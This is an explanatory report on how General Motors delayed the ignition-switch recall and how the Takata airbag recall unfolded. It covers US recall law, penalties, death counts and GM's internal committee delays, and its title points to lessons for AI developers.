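# Corporate delay in acting on safety evidence: the GM ignition switch and Takata airbag recalls, and what they suggest about AI developers

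## How a car recall begins, and the two defects

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and cut power to the airbags. Some of its engineers had known since before the switch went into production in 2002 that it turned too easily. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, sold inflators (the metal canisters whose burning propellant fills the bag) that could burst and throw fragments at the people in the car. Carmakers began recalling those in 2008 and have still not finished. People in both companies had evidence of a fault for years before the full recalls. Prosecutors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers later made many of the internal documents public, so the two delays are unusually easy to study. The delays are also relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence, which test their own models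 for dangerous abilities and largely decide for themselves what they must do about the results.

### Who decides on a recall

No US agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can check afterwards. Those standards leave a lot out, including how hard an ignition key must be to turn, so GM wrote its own specification for that. A car can meet every standard and still have a safety-related defect, which in US law means a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one.

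A maker that finds such a defect must notify NHTSA, owners and dealers. The notice to NHTSA starts the recall, and people in the trade commonly call the filing itself "a recall". The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014) reported that there were usually about 150 recalls a year, covering some 15 million vehicles, and that makers initiated virtually all of them.

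The maker has five working days to file. This deadline dates back to at least March 1971, when International Harvester, a truck maker, asked NHTSA to extend it to 15. The event that starts the deadline matters more than its length. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the five days start when the maker or NHTSA has "determined" that the defect is safety-related. The statute behind the regulation, as NHTSA's *Consent Order* with GM paraphrases it, applies when a maker learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it relates to safety.

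The word "decides" weakens the rule, because a firm with test results, crash reports and even a settled lawsuit may argue that it has not yet decided anything and that the five days have not started. The firm also has some control over when it decides. GM described its procedure in a statement of facts about its conduct that it admitted to prosecutors and that they filed with the *Verified Complaint* of the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York (2015). Only a committee of three vice presidents could order a recall, and no employee had authority to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA until that committee had decided that one existed. Under this procedure, the five days began with a meeting that GM itself scheduled. The duty to report also fell on the company, not on any individual employee.

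The argument has limits. "Good faith" presumably rules out a firm that keeps a question open just to delay the deadline. When the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York charged GM, he also described the trigger differently from the regulation, as the "discovery" of the defect, which comes well before any committee vote. GM admitted to NHTSA in May 2014 that it had missed the deadline, but the settlement did not specify when the reporting period had begun. In the same order, NHTSA addressed the loophole by forbidding GM to put off a recall meeting because it had not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a remedy for it. That ban outlasts the order's three-year term, but it applies only to GM.

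If a carmaker won't act on its own, NHTSA mostly investigates and persuades. Its staff screen complaints from the public. The Transportation Department's inspector general estimated in 2002 that they could spend about 12 minutes on each of some 34,000 complaints a year, and by 2011 they were receiving about 40,000. A panel that meets every two weeks chooses which patterns in the complaints to pursue. A preliminary evaluation then takes about four months and an engineering analysis up to a year, after which NHTSA can send the maker a letter requesting a recall. It can also order one, but if the maker resists, the agency has to prove in court that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, told Congress in 2010 that he preferred voluntary recalls because ordered ones could face long delays. Most cases never reach an order. The Congressional Research Service reported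 that NHTSA opened about a hundred investigations a year, and that around half ended in a recall or some other step by the maker.

NHTSA also collects data that makers must report whether or not they believe anything is wrong, unlike reports under the five-day rule. Congress required this in the TREAD Act of 2000, and NHTSA put it into effect with a later rule, *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects*. Every quarter, makers must send in early-warning reports with their production figures, the claims they have received over deaths (including deaths abroad), injuries and property damage, their warranty claims on certain components, consumer complaints, and reports from the field. Most of these reports are counts by model and component, so NHTSA can see that one model has more airbag claims than another, but not that the ignition switch is to blame unless somebody has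 already connected the two.

### What a late report costs

In 2014, a late report carried a civil penalty of up to $7,000 per violation. Each car counted as a separate violation, but the law capped the penalty for a related series of violations at $35 million, which a carmaker reached at 5,000 cars. Beyond that point, the penalty could not grow with the number of cars or the length of the delay. GM paid the full $35 million, or about $16 for each car in its recall. Without the cap, the maximum would have exceeded $15 billion. Congress has since tripled both amounts, so a carmaker still reaches the cap at 5,000 cars. The February 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *Civil penalty* section sets them at $21,000 and $105 million, and NHTSA adjusts them for inflation.

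Congress attached no criminal penalty to the disclosure rule, as the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York noted in the GM case. Even an egregious failure to report a known defect therefore leads to a prosecution only if the company has also broken another law. Prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud. The fraud charge arose because dealers had kept selling used cars with the switch under GM's assurances that it had checked their ignition systems and keys. GM forfeited $900 million, almost 26 times the $35 million civil penalty, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop it if the company kept to the terms of the agreement. Both charges concerned concealment and false assurances, so a firm that was slow to report but said nothing false would have faced only the civil penalty.

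### A switch and an inflator

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models used a small spring-loaded plunger to hold the key in the Run position. GM's specification called for a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from Run to Accessory, roughly what a 300-gram weight exerts when it hangs five centimetres from the axis. The switch GM installed required less, so a heavy key ring, a jolt or the driver's knee could turn the key. This shut off the engine, the power assistance for steering and brakes, and the module that senses a crash and fires the airbags, so the front airbags might not deploy in a crash. The Cobalt's module also recorded the power mode (Run, Accessory or Off) at the time of a crash. The Ion's module could not record anything after it lost power.

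Takata's inflators failed in nearly the opposite way. Takata used ammonium nitrate to create the small explosion that fills the bag, according to AP's *Another death in US attributed to Takata air bag inflators* (2024). Humidity and fluctuating heat degrade the chemical over the years. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the degraded propellant burns too quickly and ruptures the inflator, sending pieces of metal into the cabin. Even a minor crash can set this off. The danger grows with the car's age and depends on the climate where it has been kept, so a new car with the same part could pass every test. The reason the propellant degraded was disputed for years, and NHTSA did not treat the root cause as confirmed until May 2016.

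The two faults also leave different evidence. A shattered canister points to a defect, but an unopened airbag does not by itself, because airbags stay shut in many crashes for good reasons, such as an impact that was too slight or came from the wrong angle.

### How many cars and how many deaths

GM recalled 2,190,934 cars in the United States in three steps: 619,122 on February 7, 2014, 748,024 on February 25, and 823,788 on March 28. The March recall was mostly a precaution. About 90,000 faulty switches had been installed in older cars as spare parts, and GM could not tell which cars had them, so it recalled all those that might. The often-cited figure of nearly 30 million cars includes GM's other recalls that year, some for unrelated faults.

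Takata's recall is far larger. NHTSA counts about 67 million airbags from 19 vehicle makers and calls it the largest and most complex recall in US history. Many cars have more than one of the airbags, and NHTSA gives the number of vehicles as "tens of millions", though news reports often say 67 million cars, as Michigan Public (2026) did. Worldwide, more than 100 million airbags have been recalled, and the number is still rising. Honda and Toyota have recalled another 1.6 million vehicles with a type of inflator that contains a drying agent, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. None of those inflators had ruptured, but the two companies acted on early signs that the propellant was degrading.

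Three counts of deaths from the GM switch are in use, and each measures something different. GM reported 12 deaths in March 2014 and 13 by April. It counted only deaths in head-on crashes in which the front airbags had failed to open, and when one such crash killed two young women in a Cobalt, it counted the one in the front seat but not the one in the back. The statement of facts uses a similar definition and gives 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to the failure of a front airbag. That definition excludes a woman who died in Georgia in March 2010, because the claim in her case was that she had lost her power steering, although her car's power mode was Accessory. The third count, 124, comes from the compensation fund that GM set up, which applied its own standard of proof and rejected more than nine in ten claims. Its payments settled claims and were not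 engineering findings, so some of the 124 may have died for other reasons. The fund's count also leaves out people whose families went to court instead or never applied. The true number is probably well above 15, but nobody has established it.

The Takata death count has a simpler definition, but deaths can take years to enter it. NHTSA knew of ten US deaths in May 2016 and 18 in January 2021. Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024) reports that the agency confirmed the 28th in September 2024, though the driver had died in Alabama in 2018. The count has not changed since; El Cronista's *Takata recall warning* gives 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries. All 28 deaths involved inflators without a drying agent.

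Worldwide totals are harder to find. Claims Journal (2022) reported more than 30 deaths, but that figure is out of date. France alone had counted 20 by December 2025, 18 of them in its overseas territories, according to CNews' *Airbags Takata* (2025). The French and American deaths together total at least 48.

### Two kinds of delay

A company can be slow in two ways. Recognition delay is the time from the first evidence of a fault until responsible people in the company see it as a danger. Decision delay is the time from then until a formal decision to act. The dates GM admitted give a rough timeline.

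| When | What happened at GM | Which delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Tests show that the switch turns too easily | Recognition delay begins |
| Spring 2012 | Staff know that the switch can disable the airbags | Recognition delay ends after about ten years; decision delay begins |
| February 2014 | GM notifies NHTSA and recalls the first cars | Decision delay ends after about 20 months |

The ten-year figure depends on the starting date. Counting from July 2004, when the first death described in the statement of facts occurred, gives a little under eight years. The end point is also unclear, because some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would lose power if the key moved out of the Run position. Different people later had to judge whether the switch was a safety matter, and they did not make the connection until 2012.

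Read literally, the five-day rule covers neither delay, because the five days start only with the decision, when decision delay has already ended. On the prosecutors' reading, they started in the spring of 2012, and GM was about 20 months late. The rule does not cover the ten years before that on any reading, since the people responsible did not believe they had a safety defect to report.

Carmakers recalled Takata's inflators in batches from 2008 on, so Takata's history has no single timeline like this one. Both delays started over for every batch still on the road. In May 2016 NHTSA stopped waiting for Takata to decide. An amended consent order required the company to make a series of defect decisions covering an estimated 35 to 40 million inflators, on top of the 28.8 million already under recall.

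## Why General Motors did not see a safety problem before 2012

Two long accounts cover GM's ten-year delay in recognizing the safety problem: GM's 2015 statement of facts and a report by Jenner & Block, a law firm that GM hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), by the firm's chairman, Anton Valukas, follows the switch from its design to the recall. Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The two accounts are not independent, because Valukas also represented GM in its agreement with the prosecutors, who credited the company with passing them facts from his investigation. Where the accounts match, they therefore confirm each other less than they seem to. GM's engineering records, which the House Subcommittee on Oversight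 and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014) lists as hearing exhibits, are a useful check on both.

### One engineer approves a weak switch

GM began developing the switch in 1997, intending it as a common part for several models. The first target for the torque needed to turn the key from Run to Accessory was 20 newton-centimetres, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), which summarises the Jenner & Block findings. In March 2001 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, set the specification at 20 plus or minus 5, which made the minimum 15. The supplier had already told GM that the switch fell short of the specified torque.

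Tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly scored the switch "Not OK". In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, by then the supplier, reported torque readings as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres, less than two-thirds of the minimum. He warned that a stronger plunger mechanism could crack other parts of the switch, wear out early and disturb the electrical functions. DeGiorgio replied that if more torque would "destroy this switch", Delphi should do nothing. He wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and did not want to slow the production schedule. The switch went into the Ion, and in March 2002 he also recommended it for the Cobalt. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) reported 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for a new replacement part.

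DeGiorgio was weighing torque against electrical reliability and the schedule. According to the statement of facts, GM engineers were not thinking about the effect on the airbags, which some colleagues already understood. He may also have had a better option. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to the Jenner & Block team that GM had two designs to choose from in the fall of 2001 and passed over the one with a longer spring and plunger, which made the key much harder to turn.

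The approval did further damage because so few people knew about it. Valukas told the Senate that those who investigated the Cobalt did not learn until 2013 that one engineer had accepted a part far below specification. They nearly found out in November 2004, after Cobalts had stalled on GM's test track, when an engineer in the high-performance group forwarded a complaint to DeGiorgio and asked whether the switch was meeting its specification. DeGiorgio did not answer directly. A plain "no" would have told the engineers that the part was faulty. Without it, they could attribute the stalls to heavy key rings and drivers' knees. A chronology that General Motors (2014) later prepared for its recall committee lists an October 2004 inquiry into low key effort that ended without action under the code "part met requirements", although the part did not meet them.

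The Ion also sometimes failed to start in cold weather, a more conspicuous fault that embarrassed DeGiorgio and occupied the engineers. They eventually reproduced the problem with a refrigerated trailer, modified the switch and gave the new version a new part number, but the change did not address the stalls.

### How a stall became a question of cost

GM employees, including Joseph Taylor, a programme quality manager, had the engine cut out while driving early Cobalts. Taylor and others considered this an inconvenience. They reasoned that a driver could still control a stalled car and steer it to the side of the road, according to a passage of the Jenner & Block report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014).

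In November 2004, GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries over five years into whether to change the ignition switch in new cars. It closed the first in March 2005 without taking action.

1. GM engineers designated the stall a non-safety problem when they opened the inquiry.

2. That made any repair optional, so the engineers asked what each fix would cost, how long it would take and how much of the problem it would remove.

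3. Since nobody expected injuries, a fix presumably had little to offer beyond fewer complaints and fewer cars to buy back from angry customers.

4. A fix could now fail on price, on lead time or on being incomplete, and the engineers concluded that every proposal failed on all three.

5. Closing the inquiry left the designation in place. When other staff looked at cars already on the road that summer, they decided the same thing, and the matter never reached the committees that could order a recall.

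One fix that GM rejected would have cost little. General Motors' *GMX001 Lock Module Detent in RUN* (2014), a slide deck from the inquiry, priced an extra catch in the lock at 57 cents a car, plus $179,143 for tooling, with a lead time of about a year. Fitting it to all 619,122 cars in the first step of the 2014 recall would have cost about $530,000, including tooling. GM's closing note, read out at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2014, nevertheless called the tooling cost and piece prices "too high" and said that no solution was "an acceptable business case". When GM finally considered a recall, a presentation by General Motors (2014) put new switches at $37.7 million and key inserts alone at $14.2 million. Much of the difference is the cost of repairing finished cars one at a time, but nobody had to make a business case for spending $37.7 million, because the presentation listed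 the matter as a potential safety recall.

The test also worked against partial fixes. Replacing the slot in the key's head with a small hole shortens the lever on which a heavy key ring pulls. GM has admitted that this would have significantly reduced the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. The engineers objected that no proposal would completely prevent the key from turning while the car was being driven. That objection is reasonable if the problem is only an inconvenience, since the company would pay for a fix and some customers would still be annoyed. It makes little sense when lives are at risk, because a cheap fix that prevents most of the stalls is worth having until a better one is ready.

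Unlike his colleagues in the inquiry, the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager considered the stall a potential safety problem because it caused a sudden loss of power steering and power brakes. He therefore wanted a remedy regardless of cost, but he lost the argument. He was not thinking of the airbags either, so his different view of cost appears to have come from how he classified the stall rather than from knowing more about them.

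Valukas similarly concludes that GM focused on cost because it failed to see a safety defect. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, went further and said his report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. That may be true of what the employees believed they were doing, but they did weigh the price of a part against a hazard that they regarded as a nuisance.

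GM had set up a committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, with engineers from across the car's systems to notice when a problem in one part affected another. Those engineers still missed the connection between the switch and the airbags, which lost power when the switch cut it. As Valukas describes it, the committee received a presentation on March 1, 2005 with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his complaint that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" with no identifiable decision-maker, which explains why nobody had to take responsibility for the result. One accountable engineer might not have done better, though, since a single engineer had approved the switch in the first place.

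In May 2005 a brand quality manager reopened the question and pointed out that GM was having to buy back Cobalts. The engineers agreed to put the hole in the key of the 2007 model, then dropped the idea. GM made the change in 2009, for the 2010 Cobalt. An engineer involved wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea and stood on two feet".

### A bulletin without the word "stall"

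The inquiries dealt with cars still to be built. A different group, Product Investigations, handled cars already on the road, and it became involved after test cars had stalled while journalists were driving them. In June 2005, two executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then acknowledged the problem in a press statement and told a newspaper that it did not believe this was a safety issue, which a columnist at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* found funny.

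According to GM's chronology, Product Investigations opened its investigation on June 23 and closed it only five days later, and the safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot (Insurance Journal, 2014). Staff at the first review meeting in the recall process then decided that the stall was not a safety concern. None of them seems to have realised that the airbags also lost power.

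In late 2005, GM sent dealers a service bulletin telling them to give any customer who complained a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. An earlier notice to dealers, from February 2005, had said that the car could stall, but the new bulletin referred to "inadvertent turning off". The senior manager in Product Investigations had the word "stall" left out because he did not want to attract NHTSA's attention, although he knew that customers would use that word. A dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would therefore not find this one.

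Between 2005 and 2014, about 430 customers received an insert. A table by General Motors (2014) gives the count as 474, for a US fleet of about 1.5 million cars. By either count, fewer than one car in 3,000 got the only remedy GM was offering.

The missing word is the strongest evidence against the view that GM's staff simply misunderstood the problem. The senior manager may well not have known about the airbags, but he knew that a regulator might see these stalls as a safety problem, and he made that less likely. His doubt about the classification should then have been a reason to test it.

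### What the crash modules recorded

In July 2004 the driver of a Saturn Ion died after her airbags failed to open, and in November a passenger died in another Ion. A third Ion crash badly injured a man in June 2005. In each case the car had evidently lost power before the impact, which disabled the airbags and kept the car's module from recording useful data. A single crash was also easy to explain in other ways. The driver in the November crash, for example, pleaded guilty to negligent homicide.

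The Cobalt, a newer model, provided better evidence because its module kept recording. In July 2005 a 16-year-old died in Maryland in a Cobalt whose power mode read Accessory. The statement of facts lists seven serious Cobalt crashes by March 2010, including that one, with the switch in Accessory or Off. GM's staff had access to much of this evidence. In May 2009 the module's supplier told a meeting of GM employees that the power mode in a fatal September 2008 crash had at one point read Off, and that this was one of two possible explanations for why the airbags had not deployed.

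The readings showed that the module had registered Accessory or Off, but not why. The key might have slipped, or an electrical fault might have produced the same reading. Determining the cause also required knowing that the key in these cars turned far too easily, which GM had known since before production.

Different people held the two pieces of information, with some overlap. When NHTSA told GM in the spring of 2007 that it was worried about airbags in Cobalts and Ions, Product Investigations put the matter on the agenda of its first review meeting and then did no follow-up. The senior manager who supervised this had also controlled the wording of the 2005 bulletin. GM wrote in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (2014) that it could not establish how far the group had looked into the matter. Its files show that an engineer was scheduled to present on the subject in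 May 2007, but he did not remember being involved.

### One part number for two switches

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch. Delphi fitted a longer plunger and a new spring, and the part went into production some time after June 26. The change added less than a dollar to the cost of each car, plus $400,000 for tooling, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). GM's engineers had rejected such a change as too expensive a year earlier. GM now paid for it on new cars but did nothing about the older cars.

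DeGiorgio also directed that the part number stay the same, against normal practice at GM, so nobody could tell an old switch from a new one from the outside. This mattered when John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, began tracking airbag failures in Cobalts in 2007. *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014) reports that Sprague suspected a link to the ignition, noticed that the failures stopped after model year 2007, and wondered whether somebody had changed the switch. When asked in 2009, DeGiorgio denied that it had been changed.

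How investigators should have read the evidence depended heavily on that answer.

| Evidence | If the switch never changed | If GM strengthened it in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Older Cobalts crash with the power mode in Accessory or Off | The switch is a suspect | The switch is a suspect |
| Airbag failures stop after model year 2007 | Strong evidence against the switch, since newer cars have the same one | Just what a weak old switch would lead one to expect |
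| The key turns easily in older cars | Probably beside the point, since it should turn as easily in newer ones | A likely cause of the failures |
| Sensible next step | Look for some other part that changed | Compare an old switch with a new one |

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose older Cobalts had eight unexplained airbag failures and newer ones had done half as much driving. If the switch were to blame and had never changed, the newer cars should have had about four failures, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent. If the cause were another part that GM had replaced before building the newer cars, zero failures would be almost certain. The newer cars' clean record would then favour the other part by about 55 to 1. Once an investigator knows that the switch changed in 2006, both explanations predict zero failures and the ratio falls to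 about 1 to 1. The evidence may even slightly favour the switch, because that explanation also predicts roughly when the failures should stop.

If an investigator had allowed a 5 per cent chance that the switch had been changed without a new part number, the ratio would have dropped from 55 to about 15, which repeated readings of Accessory or Off could plausibly have outweighed. DeGiorgio's denial made such a change seem less likely, and if it cut the chance to 1 per cent, the ratio would have risen back to about 35. Each further year of crash data without failures in the newer cars would have added to the evidence against the true explanation.

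Sprague guessed correctly that the switch had changed even though its part number had not. This would explain why the power modes pointed to the switch but the newer cars were safe. Measuring the torque or taking a switch apart would have confirmed the change. A records search might have as well, since GM told Congress that its practice was to record design changes in a database that investigators could query. Other engineers knew about the change, and a March 2007 note in the file of an unrelated Ion inquiry mentioned it explicitly. An expert for a dead driver's family finally exposed it in a lawsuit by taking the switches apart.

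Valukas blames the unchanged part number for years of confusion. It explains much of what happened from 2007 on, but nothing before that. In 2004 and 2005 every car had the same switch, and GM's engineers knew that it turned too easily. By early 2011 staff were speaking of an "anomaly" in the ignition switch in several crashes, but in July of that year nobody at GM had yet traced it to the low torque.

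### Two reports from outside

By 2007, people outside GM had already connected the position of the ignition switch to airbags failing to open. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer examined the car and wrote in February 2007 that the ignition "appeared to have been in the accessory position", which had kept the airbags from opening. *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), a study of the crash by the Indiana University Transportation Research Center for NHTSA, reached the same conclusion that April and referred to GM's service bulletin on the keys.

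The trooper and the researchers had far less data than GM, which may have helped them. They were examining a single car, so they had no puzzling difference between model years to explain. They also started by asking why the airbags had not deployed, which led them back to the key, while GM's engineers had started with a key that turned too easily and asked whether a stall was worth fixing.

These two reports are limited evidence, because they are famous for being right and nobody has counted the police reports on similar crashes that identified no problem. NHTSA also did not make good use of the research it had paid for. Its 2007 review found 29 complaints and four fatal crashes, according to Fox Business' *House Memo Says NHTSA Failed to Investigate GM Problems*, but the agency opened no investigation.

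The trooper's report was in GM's electronic files in 2007. According to MPR News' account of the Jenner & Block findings, no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. The Center for Auto Safety doubts that it went unnoticed. NHTSA sent the head of Product Investigations an inquiry about the crash on May 4, 2007, and she answered on June 11. The group complains that the Jenner & Block report gives no indication that anyone asked her whether she had reviewed the file. Her reply suggests that the trooper's report passed through the office whose job was to look for such evidence, though it doesn't prove that she read the file closely.

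### Whether a stall was already a safety defect

Valukas found it amazing that GM's engineers did not understand in 2004 and 2005 that the airbags would fail when the ignition switch was in the Accessory position, and he treats this as the root cause of the delay. The Center for Auto Safety objects that the engineers did not need to understand this to recognize a safety problem, because GM had known for decades that a stall can itself be a safety defect.

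To show that stalling is a safety hazard, the Center for Auto Safety relies mainly on United States v. General Motors, a 1976 case about a fuel plug whose failure could stop the engine. Judge June Green ruled that the driver must then either abandon the car in traffic or, if he can, pull over, and that "both situations are dangerous". The group also cites a more recent GM decision. On May 26, 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, a GM recall committee decided to recall some 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because an electrical spike could make them stall. All 76 owners NHTSA had surveyed called stalling a safety hazard. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group counts more than 300 safety recalls over stalling.

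GM had resisted the Envoy recall, and that May it gave NHTSA officials a driving demonstration meant to show that a stalled car was still manageable. NHTSA agreed that stalls were not necessarily safety issues, but made clear that carmakers might still have to recall cars for them. In late 2004, then, whether a stall was a safety issue depended on how often the cars cut out, at what speeds, and what steering and braking the driver still had. GM's engineers seem to have assumed instead that stalls were not safety issues, without looking into these details.

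The Center for Auto Safety has the stronger argument on this point. GM thought the consequences were mild because it did not know about the airbag link, but even without that knowledge it had enough reason to treat the stalls as a possible safety defect, as the Cobalt's own performance manager did. The group goes too far when it concludes that Jenner & Block designed its report to avoid a prosecution. Investigators can accept their witnesses' explanation too readily without meaning to prevent charges, and the prosecutors, who charged GM anyway, also wrote that the engineers had not believed the problem was a safety issue.

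GM later contradicted the engineers' position. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect on its own. Many people at GM had known since 2004 that the weak switch could also cut the power steering. The fatal Georgia crash, which was blamed on a loss of power steering, happened nine days after that recall. GM left the switch in the remaining cars for almost four more years.

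## Why General Motors took 20 months to recall after finding the cause

In the spring of 2012, GM's engineers finally connected the weak ignition switch to the airbags that had not opened, but GM did not notify NHTSA until February 2014, about 20 months later. The people handling the matter knew what the switch did, so ignorance can't explain this second delay. In his Senate testimony, Valukas named "byzantine committee structures" as one of the causes. The dates GM admitted to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York show how much of the time the committees took.

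### The route to a recall

GM's written procedure had five stages.

1. The engineers in Product Investigations looked into a suspected safety problem. Starting the process was its job.

2. The group presented the problem at a weekly status review. Three people attended: a safety director from the engineering side, a lawyer, and a director from GM's Quality organisation, who took over cases that went further.

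3. If those three thought the problem might be a safety defect, a team gathered the information GM would need to carry out a recall. It had no say in whether to hold one.

4. At roughly the same time, a committee made a preliminary decision on whether the problem was a safety defect and sent its recommendation up.

5. Three vice presidents decided, usually within about a week of the third and fourth stages. The five-day deadline for telling NHTSA then began.

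The status review and the vice presidents' committee both had weekly slots. The first stage had no such schedule, and the procedure, as GM described it, set no deadline for Product Investigations to bring a case forward.

### Fish scales and an executive champion

Product Investigations assigned an investigator to the Cobalt's airbags in the summer of 2011, after GM's lawyers pressed for it. He had done little by March 15, 2012, when he complained at a meeting that he needed help from GM's electrical engineers. He suspected an electrical fault, a "bounce" in the switch that made the crash module register Accessory or Off when nobody had turned the key.

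Two weeks later a group went to a salvage yard to test that idea. One engineer noticed how easily the key turned in a wrecked 2006 Cobalt. The group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, and used them to measure the force needed to turn the key in several Cobalts. An electrical engineer then searched GM's records and found the old customer complaints and the 2005 service bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch slipping out of Run was a probable root cause. His boss told the senior manager of Product Investigations and the lawyer who advised GM's engineers on safety the same day.

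So the news reached the people who could start a recall in about a day, but it went no further. On April 23 the senior manager wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about low torque since 2005. The investigator kept pressing the electrical engineers for other explanations.

In May the safety lawyer asked a vice president to act as "Executive Champion", a senior sponsor who would push the matter along. At the champion's first meeting, on May 15, the electrical engineer presented his case against the switch, and the champion encouraged a more scientific study. This was a sensible request and delayed the work by only a week. On May 22 the engineers went back to a salvage yard with proper instruments and tested several model years of the Cobalt, the Ion and other cars. The switches in most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below GM's minimum torque, but from some point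 in the 2007 model year they met it.

The engineers now knew that a large group of cars had weak switches and that a weak switch could disable the airbags, although the tests didn't prove what had happened in any single crash or explain why the newer switches were better. If the five-working-day filing deadline had started running then, GM would have had to file by the end of the month.

### Where 619 days went

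Instead, the investigator, the senior manager, the safety director, the safety lawyer and others began to meet outside the formal process, at long intervals and under a succession of executive champions. One champion later explained that they already had the cause and were meeting to choose the best remedy and settle exactly which cars to recall. In May 2013 GM hired an outside expert to study the switch, and the investigator understood that he should pause his own work in the meantime. The expert confirmed in July that newer cars had a different switch. In late October the supplier sent GM documents showing that GM had ordered the change in 2006. GM put the case before the weekly status review only after receiving those documents.

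| Period | Days | What happened at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2012 to November 5, 2013 | 532 | First formal review |
| To November 18 | 13 | Staff drop the first date considered for a decision, citing the issue's complexity |
| To December 3 | 15 | The second date passes without a decision |
| To December 17 | 14 | The vice presidents meet and ask for further study |
| To January 31, 2014 | 45 | The vice presidents decide on a recall |

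General Motors took 619 days to issue a recall after finding the cause, and 86 per cent of that time passed before the first formal review. The deciding committee did not yet have the case, so it can hardly be blamed for that part of the delay.

The formal process would also have added little expertise. The safety director, who attended the informal meetings, could fill the engineering seat at the weekly review, and the safety lawyer came from the department that filled another seat. With the Quality director in the room, the informal group could more or less have held the formal review itself. The formal process would, however, have added a timetable. A case that entered it usually reached a decision in about two weeks, and the deadline for telling NHTSA followed straight after. Because this defect was so clear, agreeing to start the process was close to approving a recall.

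In 2005, GM's Product Investigations staff promptly brought stalls involving the same switch to the weekly review, when they thought little was at stake. They later kept the case out of that review for a year and a half after learning that people could die.

GM's structure did contribute to the delay, because cases could reach the later committees only through one group, which had no time limit for passing them on. But merging or abolishing those later committees would have saved at most 87 days. A rule that sent every suspected defect to the vice presidents within, say, a month would have addressed the other 532 days.

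The committees do bear some responsibility for the last 87 days. On December 2, the day before the second date for a decision, several of the same people held another informal meeting. The recommending committee met on December 16. NHTSA's acting head, David Friedman (2014), said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that it agreed that month to recommend a recall. After the meeting, the Quality director nonetheless told one of the three vice presidents that GM was not ready for a decision and promised to follow up before it made one. When the vice presidents met the next day, they asked for more study. Their committee normally met every week but did not take up the case again for more than six weeks, and according to Friedman, somebody at GM had asked what the rush was.

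By December, everyone involved understood that GM would have to recall the Cobalt. Some, including the safety director and the safety lawyer, openly worried about how the timeline would look to NHTSA. That worry might have hurried them, but it could also have slowed them, because GM was already a year and a half late. Another few weeks would add little to the delay, while a poorly prepared announcement would invite questions about it.

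### What GM told NHTSA in the meantime

On October 22, 2012, five months after the second set of torque tests, GM's safety director and others from the company visited NHTSA to explain how GM handled recalls, but they did not mention the switch. They described a "common global process" in which Product Investigations examined a problem and promptly handed it over, and a decision followed soon after.

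In July 2013 the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to the safety director that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act", including on other airbag faults. He didn't know about the switch either. According to the safety director's notes of a meeting two days later, NHTSA's officials accepted that GM had a robust process but worried that the company tended to focus on proving that an issue was not a safety defect.

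On November 7, 2013, two days after the switch entered the formal process, GM staff responded by showing NHTSA statistics on how much faster the company had become.

| Stage | GM's average in 2008 | GM's average in 2012 | The ignition switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the formal process | 105 days | 33 days | 532 days from the confirmed cause |
| From entry to decision | 15 days | 13 days | 87 days |
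| From identifying the issue to carrying out the recall | 160 days | 84 days | 626 days from the confirmed cause to the first filing |

The last column makes GM's delay look shorter than it was, because it starts when the cause was confirmed. By GM's count, the formal investigation had lasted about 804 days when the case reached the weekly review.

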